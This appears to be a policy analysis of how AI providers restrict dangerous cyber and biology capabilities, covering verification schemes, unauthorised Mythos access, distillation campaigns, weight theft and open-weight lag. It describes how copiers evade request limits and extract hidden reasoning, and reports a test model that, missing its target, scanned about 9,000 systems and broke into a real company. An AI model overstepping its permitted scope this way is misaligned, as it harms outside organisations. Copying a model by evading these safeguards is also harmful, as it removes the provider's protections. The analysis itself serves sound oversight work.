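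Verification turns away some defenders and lets in some attackers. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for exploits and 50 of them are attackers. Blocking everyone would refuse 950 defenders, and approving everyone would help 50 attackers. If the provider instead verifies people, and approves 80% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers, it lets in 760 defenders and 5 attackers and turns away 190 defenders. About one approved user in 150 is then an attacker, compared with one in 20 if everyone were approved. Most objections to verification are that, in practice, it will turn away too many defenders or let in too many attackers.

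*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for a more ambitious aim, differential access, in which providers use access to give defenders an advantage over attackers rather than just letting defenders through. It sets out three approaches: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. It also distinguishes three types of defender: "keystone" defenders, on whom many others depend; critical defenders with weak security; and less critical defenders who can multiply the efforts of others.

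Choosing among these groups is difficult because the organisations that are easiest to trust with a hacking tool are often not the ones that need the most help. A large software company can probably secure its accounts, review thousands of findings and fix the flaws, while a small water company may have nobody to do any of this.

### Who gets in, and what they get

Anthropic started with keystone defenders. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and health care. It chose organisations whose code is so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million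 people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access.

Selecting partners one by one works for a few hundred organisations, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore moved towards schemes that anyone can apply to. PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* that OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February with automated identity checks and later added more levels. Since August the scheme has had two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has gone from one level to three.

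| Scheme | Who can join | What the company asks for | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Selected organisations with widely used code | Security requirements | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID, business details for organisations, a description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
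| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The above, plus evidence of past work or accreditation, and tighter security | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | The above, plus proof that they may test critical systems | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Identity or business checks; a hardware key for individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
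| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger checks | Specialised hacking models, exploit writing |
| OpenAI, biology access | Organisations and laboratories | Research purpose, biosafety and security controls | Fuller answers on sensitive biology, or a specialised model |

The levels differ greatly in what they unlock. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests in a test, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and offers only to Red users, completed 95.0%.

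Blue access made so little difference because it removes only the separate filters and leaves the refusals trained into the model. The test consisted of the high-risk tasks that OpenAI reserves for Red, so Blue may still be useful for other work. But a defender who needs to confirm a serious flaw by exploiting it may get hardly any further with Blue than an anonymous user would. The test also measured only whether the model answered, not how much the answer would help.

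Individuals can't apply for Red, and OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for Blue users. An independent researcher who wants fewer refusals from an OpenAI model therefore has to use an older one, such as GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic's Defense Access, by contrast, is open to individuals and includes Mythos 5.2.

In biology, access goes mainly to institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organisations that want to use its general models for sensitive work. In an earlier scheme for selected institutions, OpenAI considered their biosafety and security controls and intended use, and still blocked some answers after approval. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialised model for drug discovery and related research. Eligible organisations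 worldwide have been able to apply for it since 11 September. OpenAI also applies differential access to biology through Rosalind Biodefense, which offers the technology to vetted partners who build defences against biological threats.

Anthropic moved more slowly. In August, even scientists with verified research accounts could still use only Opus models for biology and chemistry. Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme for life scientists, which it was developing with the US government. By November, biomedical organisations could apply for access to Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

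Relying on institutions to vouch for people probably excludes fewer legitimate users in biology than it would in cybersecurity. Dangerous biology usually takes place in laboratories, where an employer with a biosafety officer can vouch for the staff. In cybersecurity, volunteers who maintain free software and people who hunt for flaws in their spare time do much important work, and they may have nobody to vouch for them.

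### What approved users still can't do

Approval reduces the safeguards but doesn't remove them. At every level of its programme, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, and any request with a stated malicious aim. Approved users still have some legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic normally stores their data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion.

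Ordinary approval also covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and systems, and independent searches for flaws that another company has invited and set rules for. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate approval, and the clients may not send requests to the model themselves. Without this rule, an approved firm could resell access to customers Anthropic had never checked. OpenAI likewise forbids passing Daybreak on to outsiders, though it has a partner programme for security companies. OpenAI also leaves the reduced safeguards off by default, so a company has to turn them on for particular people or projects.

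According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but reduce it when combined with the other safeguards.

### Defenders who are left out

Small organisations find it harder to prove that they are legitimate. For Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts an established testing firm with a single credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report or client reference. These are sensible ways to detect a fake company, but a capable new firm will fail some of them. Reviews at this level were also taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

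Some small organisations may not need their own access because they can hire an approved firm. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI now lets partner companies build its models into products and services for their clients. Money is another obstacle. In September OpenAI launched *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that provide essential services. This is a serious attempt to reach the critical organisations with weak security that *Asymmetry by Design* describes, but it doesn't do much for a hobbyist who has found a flaw in a popular program.

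Verification can also reject legitimate users. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes being refused after passing OpenAI's identity check, even though Anthropic had approved them immediately. One complaint can't establish how common this is, but OpenAI has acknowledged that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove some Blue users' access. Those users had to reapply with no guarantee of success. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. The lack of an appeal may matter more than the error rate to a researcher whose job depends on the tool.

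Access can also depend on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. DIGIT reported that when Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations in June, other Glasswing partners, both domestic and foreign, had to wait. Anthropic and the US government also jointly review every application for Specialized Access. A power company outside the US might be more reluctant than an American one to tell the US government what it wants to test.

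This weakens the defence of American systems as well as foreign ones, because companies everywhere use much of the same software. If a maintainer in a country without access can't find a flaw in a program, attackers can use the flaw against every organisation that runs the program.

### The privacy of people who must prove themselves

To get verified, users first have to provide personal information. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals have to pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those banks use. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. This may not bother an employee of a large company, but some security researchers work under pseudonyms because criminals or governments would like to find them.

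The larger problem is that security teams handle passwords, unpatched flaws and breach victims' data, and a provider wants to keep this same material to detect misuse. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models beyond the usual 30 days if its automated systems flag them or the law requires it. Defenders are most likely to be flagged when they submit real attacks, so the most sensitive material may stay on the provider's servers longest.

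Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a system, which the company is introducing in phases, that checks for misuse while the records stay in cloud storage the customer controls. This would weaken one reason to prefer a downloaded model, but the customer would still have to send requests to Anthropic's model.

For now, some organisations can use the programme under an exemption from data retention. Anthropic can still block their requests as they arrive, but it has no past conversations to search. Exempting customers it trusts may be reasonable, but it means monitoring is weakest for some of the users with the most capable tools.

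### Stolen identities and dishonest insiders

An attacker who can't pass the checks can steal the account of someone who passed them. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, and gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to get one. The key contains a secret that never leaves the device, so an attacker who tricks the owner into typing a password still can't sign in. Companies with Red access must use single sign-on, which lets them control all their employees' accounts in one place. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest hacking model, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also requires API requests to come from network addresses the customer has registered, by default.

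A thief who copies an API key, the code a program uses to sign in, can have the same access as its owner until someone notices. To limit this risk, Anthropic makes Defense Access users replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting API keys at this level, as it already has at higher levels.

These measures protect real accounts better than they detect false ones. A criminal could register a company and spend a year building a record of respectable work, or buy a firm that already has one. Anthropic allows rejected applicants to try again after seven days, which helps an honest firm that sent the wrong document but also gives an impostor more attempts. The cost and delay should still deter many ordinary criminals, but they would matter much less to an intelligence service, which can produce real passports and run real companies.

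Dishonest employees are harder to stop, because the information they give the provider is true. Anthropic limits the number of users at its two higher levels and admits only members of the team named in the application. It also requires background checks at those levels, but asks the organisation to confirm that it has carried them out. These checks won't catch someone with no past offences. The FBI concluded, for example, that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and someone in that position would have had excellent credentials for trusted access.

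By Bostrom's reasoning, screening that lets in 5 of 50 attackers is a large improvement if each would commit a few thefts, but much less reassuring if any one of the five could start a pandemic. This is an argument for making biology access much narrower than cybersecurity access, as Anthropic did at first, even though doing so turns away more legitimate scientists.

Zhuo and colleagues also propose confining AI agents with offensive abilities to audited practice networks, known as cyber ranges, and using what the agents learn there to train other agents that can only defend. An approved user who turned criminal could then attack only a practice target. Confinement would also protect against an agent that goes beyond its instructions, which no identity check can prevent. OpenAI tries to address this risk by training GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits its user sets. But a practice network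 is never an exact copy of a company's real one, and a team investigating a break-in needs help with the systems the attacker reached.

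## How restricted capability escapes: intrusion, copying and theft

Screening users helps only while everyone who wants the model has to go through the provider. Premise 5, that the provider keeps sole possession of it, can fail in three ways: people can use the service without permission, train an imitation on its answers, or steal the weights.

| Kind of escape | What the taker gets | Safeguards that remain | What the provider can undo |
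|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use | Answers from the real model | Those on the account or system they got into | Future access, but not answers already given |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | None of the provider's own | Further copying, but not the copy |
| Theft of weights | The model itself | Trained refusals, until someone fine-tunes them away | Nothing |

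### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to the partners in Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors had apparently helped the group get access.

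Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of access beyond that vendor. A week later, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) relayed Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the access. The launch-day date and the size of the group come only from press reports.

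Bloomberg's source said that the group's members had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and the members reportedly described their motive as curiosity. People who fear reprisals have reason to make their conduct sound harmless, but Anthropic could check the claim about how they used it against any records it had of their requests.

The incident therefore supports the gatekeeper model in one respect, because Anthropic could end the access. It is less encouraging about detection, because the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after they got in. A criminal could have found and exploited many software flaws in that time, and closing the account afterwards would not have undone that.

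David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune's Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that a leak "was bound to happen". Some 40 companies had access, so thousands of people probably did too, and Lindner thought each added partner made a leak more likely. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each partner has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200, roughly the number after Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it is about 87%. Whatever the true figure for each partner, the overall chance rises with the number of partners. So besides the risk of admitting impostors, trusted access carries the risk that an attacker will get in through a legitimate defender, and each new defender adds to that risk.

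Lindner also inferred that if a random online forum could break in, China must already have done so. That is a guess, and neither Anthropic nor the press reports offered evidence for it.

### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Revoking access stops an account, but the person behind it can often get another. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. It also describes a platform that secretly provided Claude to virologists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, but the operator was back within days.

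A large market now resells such access. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes businesses that register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers, forge identity documents and, if that fails, recruit people in low-income countries to pass checks in person. They route requests from China through servers that hide their origin. The customers include students, professors and programmers as well as AI companies, and some pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because some of them save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to companies that want to train a model on them.

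Few people reach the most dangerous models this way. All the misuse in the September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one attempt to distil Fable, and Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. A provider can watch a few hundred selected customers more closely than millions of anonymous ones. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected, and in April it apparently took a news report to expose the intruders.

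### How distillation copies a model

Distillation begins with ordinary use of the service. A developer sends the stronger model, called the teacher, a large set of questions and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give the same answers. If the teacher answers a question *x* with the words *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

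where *q* is the probability the student gives to each word of the teacher's answer, given the question and the words before it. The sum is smallest when the student would have written the same answer. A company that distils its own model can also match the probabilities the teacher gave to all the words it didn't choose, which contain more information. An outsider usually sees only the finished text.

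The most valuable text is the reasoning the teacher writes before its final answer, because a student trained on it learns the steps as well as the result. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to produce rewards for reinforcement learning.

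Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. It can be cheap. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 making Alpaca, a chatbot trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Copying a leading model's ability to complete long programming tasks takes far more data, which gives the provider its best chance of stopping the copying.

### Why providers limit requests, and why limits fail

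A single request for distillation looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might send. A classifier for weapons or malware would not flag it. But a student model learns very little from one answer, so the copier has to send a great many requests. Capping each customer's requests slows copying without anyone having to judge what a request is for, which makes volume limits the main defence in principle.

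In practice, the copier divides the work among many accounts. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day if every account was active throughout the 45 days, which is fewer than many programmers send. The September report puts the campaign's peak at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from over 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 each. A strict daily cap would have caught that, but the copier could then have bought more accounts or taken longer.

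A volume limit therefore works only as well as the provider can recognise which accounts belong to the same customer. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other signs in request metadata, and tries to attribute networks of accounts to one organisation before acting. It can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. It also now makes each answer less useful to anyone trying to copy Claude by providing a summary of the model's reasoning and keeping the original encrypted.

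Copiers have found ways around this too. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign. When a company buys saved conversations from a reseller, the pattern may disappear, because real people sent those requests for their own purposes.

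### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February, against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. By September it had accused seven Chinese companies. These are its counts:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
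| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given; bought conversations from data vendors | |

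The counts cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to who copied most. The 28.8 million count in Anthropic's June letter also overlaps with the later count for Alibaba.

Some of the alleged methods go well beyond automated questions. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It accuses DeepSeek of something similar. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

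Anthropic says that before the staged release of GLM-5.3, its developer Zhipu (Z.AI) tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. If this is right, classifiers built to stop criminals also make a dangerous ability harder to distil, but one careful provider can do little while a comparable model elsewhere has weaker protection.

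Blocking questions about dangerous subjects doesn't fully stop distillation from spreading dangerous capabilities, because general reasoning helps with all of those subjects. In Anthropic's own research, a model distilled from a leading one could help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. A model distilled from Claude doesn't inherit Claude's classifiers or monitoring, so any safeguards have to come from the new model's developer.

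### How much distillation explains

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and it had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The story quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who calls distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime too three months later. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai makes a related criticism of a White House memo against distillation, arguing that the memo aims to keep access to leading AI in line with American interests.

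Some Western coverage was sceptical too. Fortune (2026) questioned where copying ends and standard practice begins. Anthropic is also open to a charge of hypocrisy, because in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But that doesn't affect whether the copying it alleges happened. Anthropic says it matched some accounts to particular researchers, and the timing of one campaign to MiniMax's public product plans. It also says other companies saw some of the same actors on their own services.

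It's much harder to say how much of the quality of Chinese models comes from copying. In February Anthropic wrote that their progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In a more specific statement for Anthropic in July, Dario Amodei said that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not level with them. Anthropic also says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

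None of this measures how much the copying helped. Anthropic can count the requests it received, but it can't see how a rival trained its model or how good the model would have been without the copied data. Even 151 million exchanges, at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, come to 151 billion tokens, a small fraction of the trillions used to pretrain a large model. That would still be a huge amount of data for the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools. Settling the question would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies can do with their own models.

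Anthropic also has a stake in the answer. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and critics cite the rapid progress of Chinese companies as proof that they don't work. If that progress comes from copying, the objection is much weaker. I think the accusations of large-scale copying are probably true, but the claim about its importance is unproven.

The US government has few tools against distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former official in charge of export controls, says in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model", so the existing controls don't apply. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend them to some uses of technology over the cloud. Uren expects the resale market to adapt to anything short of a ban. He notes that the June export controls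 on Fable and Mythos probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by stopping everyone from using the models.

### The LLaMA leak

Theft of the weights is the worst of these failures, because whoever takes them gets everything a downloader of an open-weight model gets. The best-known case was a leak that involved no hacking. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum for anyone to download.

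Meta vetted LLaMA's users, as a gatekeeper does, but gave them the model file. It could ask websites to remove copies, but it couldn't remove those people had already made, and developers soon adapted the model to run on ordinary laptops. The Mythos Preview incident similarly began with a trusted insider, but Anthropic could end it because its partners had access only to a service.

The damage was probably limited, since LLaMA was weak by present standards and Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for download that July. A leak today of a model that can break into computer networks by itself would matter much more.

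The effects of a theft depend on who the thief is. An intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, which would help one government and leave ordinary criminals no better off. An activist or a disgruntled employee might publish it, which would in effect make it an open-weight model without the testing a careful developer does before a planned release.

### How well developers guard their weights

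In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights. Each names the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
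| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

RAND identified 38 ways to attack model weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery. It judged that no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

Companies disclose only part of their security, partly because the details would help attackers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. Anthropic did not promise that the standard would protect against sophisticated state attacks or sophisticated insiders, which puts it somewhat short of RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities, but these recommendations don't show how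 secure the company's systems are now.

One of the measures Anthropic announced in 2025 limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, while a 1,000-word answer takes up about six kilobytes. If the limit were one megabyte per second, the servers could still send over 150 such answers every second, but a thief would need more than 11 days to copy the model, which would give the security team time to notice. The defence is weaker if the thief can spread the copying over many connections or bribe someone who can change the limit. Anthropic also requires a second person to approve access to the weights.

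An outside test in October 2026 gave partial evidence of how well such defences work. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents against Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents reached internal business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) lists meeting notes, salary details and staff chats about advanced models among the material they saw.

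According to Anthropic, the agents did not reach the weights, the AI systems' code or customers' conversations with Claude. Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, head of security at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and concluded that the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

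The result is mildly reassuring about the weights, since the most sensitive systems were not breached. But a spy would first want staff chats and personnel records, to learn who has access to the weights and whom to approach. Cathedral is also a small company working under a rewards programme, so we can infer little from the test about what an intelligence service could do with years to work and agents it can place on the staff.

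### Models that nobody has released

A developer has to protect a model as soon as it is worth stealing, which is usually well before release. At that stage the company may not have finished the classifiers or even measured what the model can do. A thief would get the new abilities before defenders could use them. News of a model can also leak early. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, Fortune learned of it from a database the company had left open to the public.

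Safety research produces some of the most dangerous versions of AI models. Anyone can download gpt-oss, but stealing the copies that OpenAI altered for its worst-case test would save an attacker the work and expense of making their own. The same is true of any version without refusals that a company keeps for testing.

A model under test can also do damage outside the company without being stolen, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a similar failure with an internal research model at Anthropic. When the model couldn't reach the fictional target of a hacking exercise, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. During part of the test, it identified the account it had entered as unrelated to the exercise and stopped. A developer that tests hacking abilities therefore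 has to control the model's internet access as strictly as outsiders' access to the weights.

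## How soon other developers release an equivalent model

A developer that keeps perfect control of its own model still can't stop another company from publishing one that is just as good. Premise 6 is that no unguarded equivalent appears soon. Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability and how it was measured.

### When the clock starts and stops

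Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. For a given open-weight model and test, the lag is the number of days from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well to the release of the open-weight model.

Raschka (2026) did this calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a general ability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so users of open-weight models were 93 days behind. The best closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will match it.

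A gatekeeper needs to know how long other developers will take to release an equivalent model, but that number is unknown. Published estimates look back from the newest open-weight model, so using them as forecasts assumes that other developers will keep up their recent pace.

The length of the gap also depends on the starting date. Raschka counts a closed model only once the public can use it, which leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the concern is theft, the gap starts as soon as training ends. The useful period for defenders runs from when they get access to the model until attackers get something as good.

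### General ability

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning with photos of half-built IKEA furniture, so a general index can hide large differences between skills.

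Another approach compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies this to data from the evaluator METR and gets a lag of about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

The lag looks much longer on tests whose questions are private. A forum analysis from 2026 covered nine public tests and eight private ones. For each test, it measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score until an open-weight model passed the same score, usually at intervals of five percentage points. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to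 ten months behind on the private ones.

The most likely reason is that developers train on published questions, or on similar ones, and that open-weight developers do this more. But the testing may also explain part of the difference. Evaluators often run Chinese models through other hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, doubts that any single number can describe the gap between open and closed models. The skills that popular tests measure change every 12 to 18 months, and followers do well where they can build or buy practice tasks that resemble the tests. Leading American companies pay huge sums for new practice environments, and followers, often in China, buy the same environments later for much less. Lambert expects open models to have more trouble with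 work such as accounting, law and health care, where training data is more private than it is for coding.

### Hacking ability

For the gatekeeper model, the lag in dangerous fields matters more than the general lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, and with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the main range. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

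AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model did about as well at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. By contrast, Kimi K3, which came out a month after GLM-5.2, was far behind the best American models at hacking, though Raschka puts it 95 days behind on the general index.

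Later estimates of the lag in hacking ability are no shorter. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index made only of hacking tests, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
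| Forum analysis, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, November 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

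None of these estimates covers biology, where a gatekeeper has the most harm to prevent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it didn't check whether the answers were right, so the model may still lack the knowledge to be dangerous.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best test of premise 6 so far, because several developers have since released models that are strong at hacking. The restriction could achieve much only if Mythos Preview was better than the models people could already use.

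Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in a program from building an exploit for a known flaw. Its results are fairly clear for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but they were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited free software, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

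In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He cites no test. He complains that Anthropic won't release details, but without those details his own denial is hard to support too.

The security start-up AISLE has better evidence for his view. It found that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE only asked models to reason about exploits, not build them. AISLE also didn't claim to have rediscovered one of the best-known flaws, in the operating system OpenBSD.

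Schneier may be roughly right about finding flaws, though Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. If he is right, substitutes for this skill already existed in April, so restricting the model withheld little from attackers. It withheld much more in exploit development, which attackers also need.

### The models that followed

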